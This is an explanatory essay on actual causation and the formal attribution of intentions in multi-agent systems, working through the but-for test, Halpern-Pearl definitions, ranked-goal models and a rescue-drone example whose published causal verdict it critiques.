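# Actual causation and attribution of intentions in multi-agent systems

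## The question and the idea of an actual cause

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular effect it brought about, such as a spark and the fire it started. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define this relation exactly, mostly using physical test cases such as fires, rocks and broken bottles. More recent work applies the same tools to what agents want. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on goals and information, whether a person, a robot or a program. When one agent asks, orders or persuades another to do something, the second agent's intention to do it also has a cause, which one can try to identify exactly.

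*Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) gives a simple example. A rescue drone sets out for a destination, intending to pass through a particular waypoint. After take-off, its controller tells it there is a thunderstorm at that waypoint and asks it to fly through a different one. The drone does so, and later somebody asks why it took that route.

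That person could be asking what caused the outcome, the drone's arrival at the second waypoint. The cause was its flight there. Or the person could be asking what the drone intended by that flight. An intention here is a goal that an agent is actively pursuing, with no claim about inner experience, and the drone's was to visit the second waypoint. Or the person could be asking what caused the drone to have that intention. The obvious answer is the controller's request, but proving it requires formal accounts of both goals and causes.

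The answers to these questions can differ, though the questions are easy to confuse because the answers agree in this story. A gust of wind could have carried the drone to the same spot without the drone intending to go there. An engine failure could have kept it away despite its intention. A drone with its own weather radar might have formed the same intention without being asked. Tracing an intention back from the agent who acted (the actor) to the agent who asked (the requester) therefore requires a notion of cause that applies to intentions as well as outcomes. The available notions all began as accounts of what causes outcomes.

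### Why the but-for test is not enough

Actual causation concerns single events, while general causation concerns kinds of events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. The general claim can be true even if something else caused David's cancer. Likewise, it can be true that drones of a certain make follow their controllers' requests but false that a particular drone turned because of a particular request. General claims are useful for forecasting, whereas courts and accident investigators look for the actual cause in one past sequence of events, with most of the facts already known.

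The usual test for an actual cause is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it. Lawyers use this test. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008; journal version 2005) quotes David Hume's formula from 1748, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built the modern theory on this idea in 1973, adding that a cause may also reach its effect through a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before.

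The test fails when there is a backup. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. People say that Suzy broke the bottle, yet it would have broken without her. Lewis's chains do not help, because the shattering does not depend even on the last link, Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, since Billy's would have hit it instead. This is preemption, in which one event causes an effect before another event that would otherwise have caused it. Preemption also comes up in court. Halpern and Pearl mention a house that one fire burns down shortly before a second fire arrives, and juries readily name the first fire as the cause. A controller's request would raise the same difficulty if a second controller stood ready to send it.

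The test also fails in cases of over-determination, where several events occur together and fewer of them would have been enough. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, use the example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same instant, each with a fatal bullet. Neither shot can be singled out as the real cause. If either soldier had not fired, the prisoner would still have died, so the test counts neither shot as a cause. The legal scholar James Stewart, in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, applies this to a squad of eight. Each soldier can think "I didn't really make a difference", and if people are responsible only for the differences they make, nobody is responsible for the death.

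### Structural causal models and Halpern's definition

Most attempts at repair use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how the value of each depends on the others. Exogenous variables have no equation and take their values from outside the model. A full setting of these variables is called a context. Every other variable is endogenous and has exactly one equation. Like an assignment in a computer program, the equation uses the values on the right to set the variable on the left, but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value, keeps all the other equations and solves again. The definitions below assume that the equations contain no loops, so that each context has exactly one solution.

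For the bottle, let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks' hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle's shattering. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. The context sets ST and BT to 1, and the other equations are:

- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

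Under Halpern's modified definition, an event X = x, where X may be one or more variables, is an actual cause of an effect φ in a given model and context when three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of endogenous variables, possibly empty, and some other value x′ for X, such that φ would not have happened had X been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. In symbols: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
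- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If a cause consists of several events, each one is *part of a cause*. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any individual event that passes that test is a cause. The set W is needed for cases in which a backup hides the effect's dependence on the cause.

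Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking. If ST is changed to 0 while BH is held at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause, or even part of one. If BT is changed to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still breaks, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

The situation used to show that Suzy's throw is a cause is odd, because Billy throws straight, nothing is in his way, and his rock still fails to hit. Halpern defends it on the grounds that people already argue this way. When asked why they blame Suzy and not Billy, they point out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not, and AC2 allows us to hold that fact fixed. This defence depends on a model that includes the fact. If the model has only the variables ST, BT and BS, and the single equation BS = ST ∨ BT, the two children are interchangeable and no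 definition can distinguish their roles. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal verdict is relative to a model. They consider this a merit because it turns disagreements about causes into disagreements about which model describes the situation better.

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition differs from the modified one only in AC2. It allows the variables in W to take values they did not actually have, so one can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that Billy never threw. On its own, this rule would also count Billy's throw as a cause, since one could equally imagine that Suzy never threw. The 2005 definition therefore also requires that, with X at its actual value, φ still comes about when any subset of W takes the imagined values and any subset of the remaining variables keeps its actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because, if Suzy does not throw and BH stays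 at its actual value of 0, the bottle does not break even though Billy throws.

The extra freedom creates a problem, which Halpern illustrates with an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the cup, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote caused the survival, because the definition lets us imagine that the coffee was poisoned. The modified version doesn't allow this, so the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. That seems closer to right, though Halpern grants that intuitions may differ. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and says the best one can do is show that it is useful.

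### The firing squad

Hopkins and Pearl's *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus* gives an example with more than one agent in the causal chain. A captain gives an order, two riflemen shoot accurately at the same time, and the prisoner dies. The model has four endogenous variables: C for the captain's order, R1 and R2 for the shots, and D for the death. An exogenous variable U determines whether the captain gives the order.

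- C = U
- R1 = C
- R2 = C
- D = R1 ∨ R2

In the story U = 1, and so everything else is 1 as well.

The captain's order passes the plain but-for test, because if C is changed to 0, both riflemen hold their fire and D becomes 0. W can stay empty. Halpern proves that any event that passes this test is a cause under all versions of the definition. A single shot fails AC2. If R1 is changed to 0, the other rifleman still shoots, and holding C or R2 at its actual value only keeps that second shot in place. If both shots are changed to 0, the prisoner lives, even with the order held fixed at 1. The pair of shots is therefore a minimal cause, and each shot is part of it. Under the 2005 version, each shot is a cause by itself, because one may imagine that the other rifleman did not fire.

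| Candidate | But-for test | 2005 version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain's order | passes | cause | cause |
| One rifleman's shot | fails | cause | part of a cause |
| Both shots together | passes | not minimal | cause |

Philosophers disagree about whether each shot is individually a cause. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is individually a cause. Andreas and Günther reach the same verdict by deleting information about what happened until the model no longer settles whether the prisoner dies, then restoring the information that one shot was fired. The death follows, so the shot is a cause, and the method doesn't require imagining that anything was absent. Fischer, in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, questions whether the strict and permissive definitions are rival accounts of a single concept.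 The dispute matters little for the riflemen, because being part of a cause is still a connection to the death, and that is enough to remove the excuse that the but-for test gave Stewart's soldiers.

The versions agree that the captain's order is a cause of the prisoner's death, even if a lieutenant would have given the order had the captain not done so. With the lieutenant as a backup, the order fails the but-for test, since the prisoner would have died anyway. But the lieutenant in fact said nothing, and if we hold that fixed and remove the captain's order, nobody fires. So someone who gets others to act is still a cause even if a replacement was available.

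### What the equations leave out

This analysis has no variable for what anyone intended. It treats the captain's order as a cause of the death in the same sense that a faulty switch might be. Being able to apply the same method to switches and captains could be seen as a strength, but the result depends on the equations R1 = C and R2 = C, which model the riflemen as shooting if and only if the captain tells them to.

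Suppose instead that rifleman 1 hates the prisoner and would have fired at that moment even without the order. An onlooker would see the same order, the same two shots and the same death. But R1 no longer depends on C, so the captain's order is now only part of a cause of the death rather than a cause. If both riflemen would have fired anyway, the order is not even part of a cause. Whether the captain caused the death therefore depends on why the riflemen fired, and whoever writes the equations has already answered that question before the causal analysis starts.

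The same gap appears in Halpern and Pearl's example of two arsonists who drop matches in a forest. Their model puts the arsonists' motivation and state of mind into the exogenous variable, and under their definition only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. An arsonist's intention in that model therefore neither has a cause nor causes anything. A modeller could add an endogenous variable for the intention of rifleman 1, place it between the order and the shot, and show that the order was a but-for cause of it. That would partly fill the gap, but the equations would treat the intention like any other binary variable. They would not represent it as a goal that can conflict with the rifleman's other goals or be given up when he learns something new.

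Hopkins and Pearl add a little motivation when they rewrite the story in the situation calculus, a logic that describes a history as a sequence of actions. In their version, the captain can signal only if he wants to, and a rifleman can shoot if he has seen the signal.

Hopkins and Pearl's reason for changing the language still matters for intentions. If a man blows out a candle that had five minutes of wax left, most people would say he did not cause the darkness in the room an hour later. But if a man sets an alarm clock, and his wife, who was about to set it for the same time, finds it already set and leaves it alone, he did cause it to ring. The two stories have the same equations, so a definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer for both. According to Hopkins and Pearl, the stories differ because darkness is an enduring condition and ringing is an event. An intention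 is also an enduring condition. An agent may acquire it in a moment and hold it for days, so a theory of what caused it must be able to identify when it began.

Knowing what caused an outcome also doesn't settle what anyone deserves for it. *Responsibility* depends on what an agent contributed to the outcome or could have done about it. *Blame* also depends on what the agent expected and how burdensome acting otherwise would have been. *Accountability* means having to answer to someone for the outcome, by explaining it and possibly facing a sanction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) hold in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that a judgement of moral responsibility requires causality, blameworthiness and intention. The firing-squad model covers only causality.

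Computer scientists who work on agents have criticized this omission for some time. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, note that the Halpern-Pearl approach correctly identifies the captain's order and both shots as causes, but object that treating the order as just another variable makes it hard to work out what it led the riflemen to believe and want, or how much freedom it left them. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) similarly criticizes a logical account of what agents know about causes for ignoring motivation. In the firing squad example, the equation R1 = C is the same for a rifleman who fires out of duty and for one who fires because the captain would otherwise shoot him.

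## Intention as a goal that another agent can change

A request can cause an intention only if intentions can begin. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* requires this of every effect, which must be false at the start of the scenario (the sequence of actions that actually took place) and true later. The drone's intention to visit the second waypoint seems to meet this condition, since the drone took off without that intention and had it by the time it changed course.

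Not all philosophers accept that an intention is a state with a beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Donald Davidson's early view that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of the agent's reasons. On that view, a request could cause the action, and perhaps the desires and beliefs behind it, but not a separate intention. Davidson later abandoned this view because people can intend to do things they have taken no steps towards, such as reviewing a book they haven't opened. Michael Thompson also denies that intending is a mental state. He thinks that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. His view leaves more room for causes, since something can still cause the person to start. Most philosophers of action nevertheless treat intention as a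 state of mind, and the formal models described here represent it as one.

### Desires, intentions and side effects

An intention differs from even a strong desire in that it has to be consistent with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both. He can rationally want both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman explains that intentions are parts of plans, which people make to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. A plan is no use for coordination if it can't be carried out in the world as the agent believes it to be.

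Intending something is also different from doing it intentionally. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He hits one through skill, and so hits it intentionally. But he was trying just as hard to hit the other, so if he intended to hit the first, he also intended to hit the second. It would be irrational to have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, and his strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. If he is right, an agent can try to do something and succeed without having intended it, which matters when inferring intentions from behaviour.

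Foreseen side effects raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he finds out that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, but he neither wants nor intends the harm. He only knows that it will follow from his pumping. His employer's request explains his intention to pump. Whether it also gave him an intention to poison depends on how a theory distinguishes intentions from side effects.

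*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expressed Bratman's account of intention in logic. *Rational Agents* (Khan, 2018) describes their definitions. An agent has an *achievement goal* if it wants something to be true eventually and believes that it is false now. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will not drop it until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An intention is a persistent goal in which the agent also acts knowingly, rather than reaching the result by accident. Cohen and Levesque realized that such an agent would be fanatical, so they also allowed goals that the agent may drop once a further condition fails. That condition can be another agent's intention. For example, if I am fetching your coat only because you want it, I can stop when you no longer want it.

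This is a natural way to model a request, but it makes the start of an intention hard to identify. As Khan notes, one cannot tell whether a goal is persistent in Cohen and Levesque's sense until the agent drops it, because the definition depends on when and why the agent does so. For a causal analysis, one needs to know whether the agent has the intention immediately before and immediately after a request. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) leaves persistence out of the definition. It treats intention as an attitude that cannot be reduced to belief and desire, then adds separate rules for how long different types of agent keep their intentions.

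### Histories, knowledge and ranked goals

Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance took another approach. In their model, the one later extended to requests, an agent's intentions at a given moment depend only on its knowledge and goals at that moment.

The model uses the situation calculus, the logic of action histories that Hopkins and Pearl used for the firing squad. A *situation* is a history of actions. In the initial situation, S0, nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Different actions lead to different situations, so the possible histories form a tree.

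A *fluent* is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as the drone's location. Each action has preconditions, and each fluent has a rule specifying exactly which actions change it. For example, the drone is at a location after an action if the action was flying there, or if the drone was already there and the action was not flying somewhere else. Since only actions change fluents, a fluent that becomes true does so at a particular action in the history.

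Knowledge works in much the same way. In each situation, the agent considers certain situations possible, and it knows a statement if the statement is true in all of them. When the agent learns a statement, it rules out the situations in which the statement is false. The actual situation is always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever it knows is true. This seriously restricts a theory of how agents influence each other, because a requester cannot change another agent's mind by lying to it.

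Goals concern the future, so Khan and Lespérance add *paths*. A path is an infinite sequence of situations, each reached by an action that is possible in the one before. One can think of a goal as the set of paths on which the agent gets what it wants. The agent might want to reach a destination eventually, keep something true forever, or do one thing before another.

An agent can have many goals, ranked from level 0, the most important, downwards. The goals may conflict, and some may be impossible. In Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, the agent's intentions come from going down this list. Start with every path that begins in a situation the agent considers possible. At each level, check whether any of the remaining paths satisfy the goal at that level. If some do, keep those and discard the rest. If none do, ignore the goal and move on. In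 symbols, let A(n) be the paths that remain after level n, and G(n) the paths that satisfy the goal at level n:

- A(n) = A(n−1) ∩ G(n), if this intersection is not empty
- A(n) = A(n−1), otherwise

The agent intends whatever is true on every path that remains at the end. Goals that helped narrow down the paths are *active*, and goals the agent had to ignore are *inactive* but stay on the list.

Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent who wants, in order of priority, to be always rich, to get a PhD eventually, and to be always happy. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. She therefore intends to be rich and happy, and her goal of getting a PhD is inactive. Then she goes bankrupt, which makes being rich impossible. Her goal of getting a PhD becomes active, and because it ranks above being happy, she no longer intends to be happy.

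Nobody asked her to get a PhD, and her list of goals has not changed. The bankruptcy gave her a new intention by removing an obstacle to an old goal. She also lost her intention to be happy, although happiness was still possible and she had never decided to give it up. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that this makes intentions in their model less persistent than Bratman's. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that agents with limited resources rationally resist reconsidering their earlier intentions, often out of habit and without deliberation. The agent in the model reconsiders all its intentions after every action. In his thesis, Khan calls such agents "optimizing" and also develops "committed" agents, which keep their current intentions even when a chance arises to pursue an incompatible goal of higher priority.

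### Informing and requesting

In the original model, an agent changes its own list of goals by adopting or dropping them. It can adopt only a goal it doesn't already have, and it chooses the new goal's level. Goals already at that level or below move down by one. Rostamigiv and Khan use two communicative actions, which work differently, to let agents change each other's minds.

The first is *inform*. An agent can inform another of something only if it knows that it is true and does not know that the other agent already knows it. Informing changes what the receiver knows but not its list of goals. It can still change what the receiver intends, because a goal becomes inactive if the receiver learns that it can't be achieved.

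The second is *request*, which has its own precondition rule and changes the list directly. When a requester asks an actor to bring something about, the new goal goes in at level 0 and every other goal moves down one level. This is the same as adopting a goal at the top level, except that the requester chooses the goal.

The drone starts with two goals. The more important is to reach its destination, and the other is to visit the first waypoint before it gets there. One precondition of flying to a place is that the drone does not know of a thunderstorm there. The storm is there from the beginning, but the flight becomes impossible only when the controller passes on the warning. The table shows the drone's goals after take-off and after each of the controller's two messages.

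| Level | After take-off | After "inform" (storm at first waypoint) | After "request" (visit second waypoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reach destination: active | Reach destination: active | Visit second waypoint: active |
| 1 | Visit first waypoint on the way: active | Visit first waypoint on the way: inactive | Reach destination: active |
| 2 | none | none | Visit first waypoint on the way: inactive |

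The drone can still go to its original destination after visiting the second waypoint. If the controller had asked it to hover at the second waypoint forever, that request would also have been added at level 0, and the original destination would have become inactive.

Level 0 does not guarantee that the drone will intend what it was asked to do. If the controller had first warned of the storm and then asked the drone to fly into it, the goal would have gone to the top of the list. But it would have stayed inactive, because no path that the drone considers possible satisfies it, and the drone would not have formed the intention the controller wanted.

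### An actor that always complies

The actor always does as it is asked unless the request is impossible. It accepts a request even if the request conflicts with what it currently intends, and its other intentions change to accommodate the new one. Rostamigiv and Khan describe their agents as "extremely cooperative" and say that this is a simplification.

One odd consequence is that the latest request always takes priority. Suppose a stranger contacts the drone just after the controller does and asks it to land in a field. The stranger's goal goes in at level 0 and the controller's moves down to level 1. If the two goals conflict, the drone will obey the stranger only because the stranger spoke last.

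*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* mentions two ways to relax the assumption. The actor could accept requests only from sources it trusts, which would exclude the stranger, or it could rank requested goals below its own core goals. If one of the drone's core goals were never to fly over a crowd, a request to fly over one would be ranked below that goal and remain inactive. Under the rules for ranked goals, however, the requested goal would stay on the list and could become active if the core goal later became impossible to satisfy. An agent that should never do certain things on request would have to reject such goals outright.

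An earlier model by Steven Shapiro and colleagues already allowed for refusal. According to Khan, an agent in that model adopts a requested goal unless it has a conflicting goal or is unwilling to serve that requester in that matter. The requester can also cancel the request, which returns the agent's goals to what they would have been without it. Adding these features would make the newer model more realistic, but it would also make the causes of an intention harder to trace. If an agent accepts a request because it trusts the requester, then that trust and whatever earned it also help explain the intention.

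The simplifying assumption of full compliance also hides a distinction that Mao and Gratch wanted a theory of social causation to capture, between the rifleman who fires out of duty and the one who fires because the captain would otherwise shoot him. If both comply automatically, the captain's order puts the goal of firing at level 0 for both, whatever their reasons. If the order instead put that goal below their core goals, the model could distinguish the two cases. The frightened rifleman might have a core goal of not killing prisoners and a higher-ranked goal of staying alive. He would fire only because the threat had left him no way to satisfy both. The model could therefore represent pressure without the assumption of full compliance.

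### Does the drone intend too much?

The model has a more basic difficulty, which would remain even if actors could refuse. In this model, an agent intends whatever is true on all the paths that remain after it has gone through its goals, including many things it isn't trying to bring about. In particular, Khan and Lespérance prove that an agent intends everything it knows to be inevitable. In the example, storms don't start or stop, so once the controller has told the drone about the storm at the first waypoint, that storm is on every path the drone considers possible. By the definition, the drone now intends the storm to be there, and the controller's message caused this intention.

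Khan and Lespérance answer that these things hold in the worlds the agent intends to bring about, but that the agent is not actively pursuing them. That is a reasonable way to read the formula, but it means that the formula does not define intention as a goal the agent is actively pursuing. This matters because the same problem arises with the man at the pump, not only with storms. Once he knows that the water is poisoned, the household is poisoned on every path on which he does his job, so the model does not distinguish his intention to pump from an intention to poison.

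The standard example is a visit to the dentist. A patient intends to have her teeth fixed and believes that this always hurts. If she therefore intends to be in pain, Khan observes, she should try to find some other way to be in pain if the treatment turns out to be painless. He distinguishes several versions of the requirement that a theory avoid this result. A weak version covers side effects that the agent believes will follow, and the strongest also covers those that follow by logic alone. Cohen and Levesque's theory meets some of the weaker versions, but Khan thinks it does so for the wrong reason. It allows the patient not to intend the pain because she might believe that she is already in pain and so has no need to achieve it. Konolige and Pollack's theory, which uses a different kind of logic for intention, meets the strongest version.

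Khan and Lespérance have their own partial remedy. They call an intention *primary* if it follows from a single active goal on the list. The paths that satisfy a goal can include ones the agent knows will not happen, because the agent removes these only when working out what to intend. Some of the paths that satisfy the goal of having one's teeth fixed are therefore painless, so the patient has no primary intention to be in pain. The remedy is partial because anything that follows logically from a single goal still counts as a primary intention. Rostamigiv and Khan also use the broader notion of intention, which covers everything true on all the remaining paths, when they analyse the causes of intentions.

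Rostamigiv and Khan's map has four locations: the start, the destination and the two waypoints. The drone can fly only from the start to either waypoint and from either waypoint to the destination. After the warning it can no longer fly to the first waypoint, so every path on which it reaches its destination goes through the second. Reaching the destination is still an active goal, so the drone already intends to visit the second waypoint after the warning and before the request. Rostamigiv and Khan, however, name the request as the only cause of that intention.

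A third route around the storm would remove the problem, since the drone would still have a choice after the warning and the request would determine which route it took. Even on the original map, the request changes the drone's goals. Before the request, the drone would visit the second waypoint only to reach its destination, so it would have no reason to go if the destination closed. The request makes the visit a goal in its own right, so the drone would go even then.

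## When a request is the actual cause of an intention

Deciding whether the request or the warning gave the drone its intention requires an exact definition of a cause in a history of actions. This work builds on a definition that Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski published in 2018 for physical effects. Khan and Lespérance (2021) rewrote it in *Knowing Why* to also cover what agents know. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* first extended it to what agents intend, and Khan and Rostamigiv (2023) gave the full formal version in *On Explaining Agent Behaviour via Root Cause Analysis*.

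### Primary and indirect causes

The definition looks for causes in a scenario, which here means a single list of actions in a known order. Each action has a time stamp, starting from 0, so that one can tell apart two occurrences of the same action. An action a at time t is the *primary cause* of an effect φ if:

- φ was false immediately before a, and
- φ was true immediately after a and stayed true until the end of the scenario.

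Exactly one action meets both conditions. Every effect must be false at the start and true at the end, so there is a last action at which it became true.

Earlier actions may have prepared the way. To find them, let a′ be the primary cause of φ. Cut the scenario off just before a′ and replace φ with a new effect:

φ′ = a′ is possible, and φ would hold after a′

Whatever caused φ′ in the shortened scenario is an *indirect cause* of φ. One repeats this step with each new cause, stopping when the new effect has been true since the beginning. So an action can be an indirect cause by making a later cause either possible or effective.

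Khan and Lespérance's example is a robot that starts out holding a block. It can hold only one block at a time, and a block breaks when the robot drops it only if the block is fragile. The robot does five things:

- Time 0: it drops the block, which survives.
- Time 1: it cools the block rapidly, which makes it fragile.
- Time 2: it cools a second block.
- Time 3: it picks the first block up again.
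- Time 4: it drops the first block, which breaks.

The drop at time 4 is the primary cause of the breakage. Picking up the block made the drop possible, and cooling the block allowed the drop to break it, so both are indirect causes. Cooling the second block is not a cause.

The harmless drop at time 0 is also an indirect cause, because the robot needed an empty gripper to pick the block up. This is odd, since if the robot had skipped the first drop, it would still have been holding the block at time 4 and would have broken it anyway. The definition is based on the sequence of events that actually led to the effect, including any unnecessary steps.

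If the block had been fragile from the start, the first drop would have broken it and would be the only cause, because the second drop would have come too late. In such cases of preemption, the cause under the definition is the event that made the effect true, not a later event that could otherwise have done so.

Effects can also be mental. Khan and Lespérance describe a thief who goes to a bank, waits in a queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Going to the bank and peeking cause the thief to know the PIN. Those two actions, together with stealing the card and withdrawing the money, cause the thief to have the money. Peeking changes only what the thief knows, but it helps cause a physical effect because withdrawing money requires knowing the PIN.

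The definition of actual cause used for knowledge applies to intentions without change. In the goal model described earlier, an agent either has a given intention or lacks it in each situation, so the statement "agent d intends that p", written Int(d, p), can serve as an effect. Its negation can too, which makes it possible to ask why an agent gave up an intention.

### The drone's seven actions

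*Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States (Extended Abstract)* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) applies the definition to a longer version of the drone story that adds a second drone, D2, to the original, D1. The last two columns of the table, derived from the map and the rules for goals, show D1's intentions just after each action.

| Time | Action | Does D1 intend to visit the second waypoint? | Does D1 intend to go by the first waypoint? |
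|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D1 takes off | no | yes |
| 1 | The controller tells D1 about the storm at the first waypoint | yes | no |
| 2 | The controller asks D1 to visit the second waypoint | yes | no |
| 3 | The controller tells D2 about the storm | yes | no |
| 4 | The controller sends D2 a request for the same goal | yes | no |
| 5 | D1 flies to the second waypoint | already there | no |
| 6 | D1 flies to its destination | already visited | no |

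Rostamigiv and Khan ask what caused D1's intention to visit the second waypoint, looking only at the first five actions, before D1 has flown anywhere. They conclude that the request to D1 at time 2 is the only cause, and that the request to D2 at time 4 is not one.

They are right that the request to D2 did not cause D1's intention. A request changes only the recipient's list of goals, and D1 already had the intention before the controller sent D2 anything. A cruder method, such as listing every request for that goal made before the flight, would have counted the requests to both D1 and D2 as causes.

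The definition also explains why D1 gave up its original route. The warning made D1's goal of visiting the first waypoint inactive, and no later action reactivated it. The statement "D1 does not intend to go by the first waypoint" therefore became true at time 1 and stayed true, which makes the warning its primary cause. The warning is also the only cause, since the take-off did not contribute: the controller could have sent the same warning while D1 was on the ground, with the same result.

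### The warning or the request

The problem is that the table's other intention column changes from "no" to "yes" at time 1, before the request. The warning leaves D1 no route to its destination except through the second waypoint, so D1 already intends to go there. It did not intend this before the warning, because its preferred route ran through the first waypoint, from which no route leads to the second. The intention cannot lapse before the request, because the storm is permanent and a drone in this model never forgets what it has learned.

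So the intention appeared at time 1 and lasted. By the definition, the warning is its primary cause, and the take-off is not an indirect cause, for the same reason as before. The request is not a cause because it came after the intention. Rostamigiv and Khan's conclusion does not follow from their definition and map.

The request would be the only cause if the controller had sent the same two messages in the opposite order, because the request would then have come first. It would also be the only cause, as Rostamigiv and Khan intended, if the map had the third route suggested earlier.

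Even on that larger map, the warning is not an indirect cause of the intention. D1 puts a requested goal at the top of its list, so the request would have worked without the warning. If D1 instead ranked requested goals below its own, one of the refinements discussed earlier, the warning would be an indirect cause. Without it, D1 would have kept to its preferred route through the first waypoint, and the requested goal would have stayed inactive.

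| Version of the example | Causes of D1's intention to visit the second waypoint |
|---|---|
| Original map, warning before request | the warning |
| Original map, request before warning | the request |
| Third route, warning first, requested goals ranked highest | the request |
| Third route, warning first, requested goals ranked lowest | the request (primary) and the warning (indirect) |

In the original story, it hardly matters for attribution whether the warning or the request caused the intention, since the controller sent both. But if a weather service had sent the warning, then under the definition the intention would be due to the weather service, and the controller's request would not count as a cause. Rostamigiv and Khan remark that in their framework an intention is usually due to somebody's request. The drone example shows that information can easily cause an intention too, by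 leaving an agent only one way to get what it already wanted. The bankruptcy in the earlier example also caused an intention, by making an old goal active again.

The request is the primary cause of a narrower effect, "D1 has a separate goal of visiting the second waypoint", because this became true only at time 2. This effect is arguably closer to what people mean when they say that someone did something because they were asked. However, Rostamigiv and Khan analyse a different effect, and D1 could have this separate goal without intending to pursue it.

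### Requests that come too late

In *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, an agent cannot request a goal that the actor already has. No scenario can therefore include a reminder, or a second order that repeats the first, such as a colonel's confirmation of what the captain has just told the riflemen. In practice, the colonel's order might persuade a rifleman who was about to refuse, or keep him in place if the captain changed his mind.

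This rule may even exclude the request in the drone scenario, depending on what counts as already having a goal. If only the entries on D1's list count, the controller can make the request, because the list has no separate entry for visiting the second waypoint. But D1 could also count as having a goal if that goal is true on every path that satisfies some entry on the list. Once D1 has heard the warning, every path that satisfies "reach the destination" includes a visit to the second waypoint. D1 would then already have the goal, so the request at time 2 would be impossible. A third route would solve this problem as well.

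A second request becomes possible if the actor drops the goal after the first. Suppose the controller asks D1 to visit a waypoint, D1 drops the goal, and the controller asks again. The second request is the primary cause of D1's final intention. Dropping the goal is an indirect cause, because the controller could not have repeated the request while D1 still had the goal. The robot's first drop played the same role in the earlier example. Few people would say that D1 intends to go partly because it once decided not to.

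Other actions preserve an intention without creating it. If a stranger were about to ask D1 to land in a field and the controller jammed the stranger's radio, the jamming would help explain why D1 still intended to visit the second waypoint. It would not be a primary cause, since D1 had the intention before and after the jamming. Researchers call an action that removes a threat to an existing effect a *maintenance cause*. Rostamigiv and Khan leave such causes to future work. They also require actions to occur one at a time, so two requesters can never ask at the same moment, and the first request counts as the cause.

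### What would have happened otherwise

The definition of a primary cause does not mention what would have happened without it. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (2020), Khan and Soutchanski relate the definition to the but-for test, which they adapt to histories where some actions rely on others. They remove an action from the scenario, along with any later actions that become impossible as a result, and check whether the effect still holds at the end. If it does not, the effect depends on that action. They prove that every action the effect depends on in this sense is a cause by Batusov and Soutchanski's definition.

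Some causes fail the test. The robot's first drop is one, because the block would have broken without it. Preemption produces others. In Khan and Soutchanski's example, one hacker can take over a car by copying its key signal, but only if the car is at the hacker's intersection. Another hacker can attack the car from anywhere if its software is out of date. The scenario runs as follows:

- The remote hacker takes over the car.
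- The owner recovers it.
- The driver goes to the local hacker's intersection.
- The local hacker takes over the car.
- The remote hacker attacks again.

The first attack isn't a cause of the car's final condition, because its effect did not last. The local hacker's attack is the primary cause, and the drive is an indirect cause because it brought the car within the local hacker's reach. But without the local hacker's attack, the last attack would have succeeded instead, so the outcome does not depend on the local hacker's attack.

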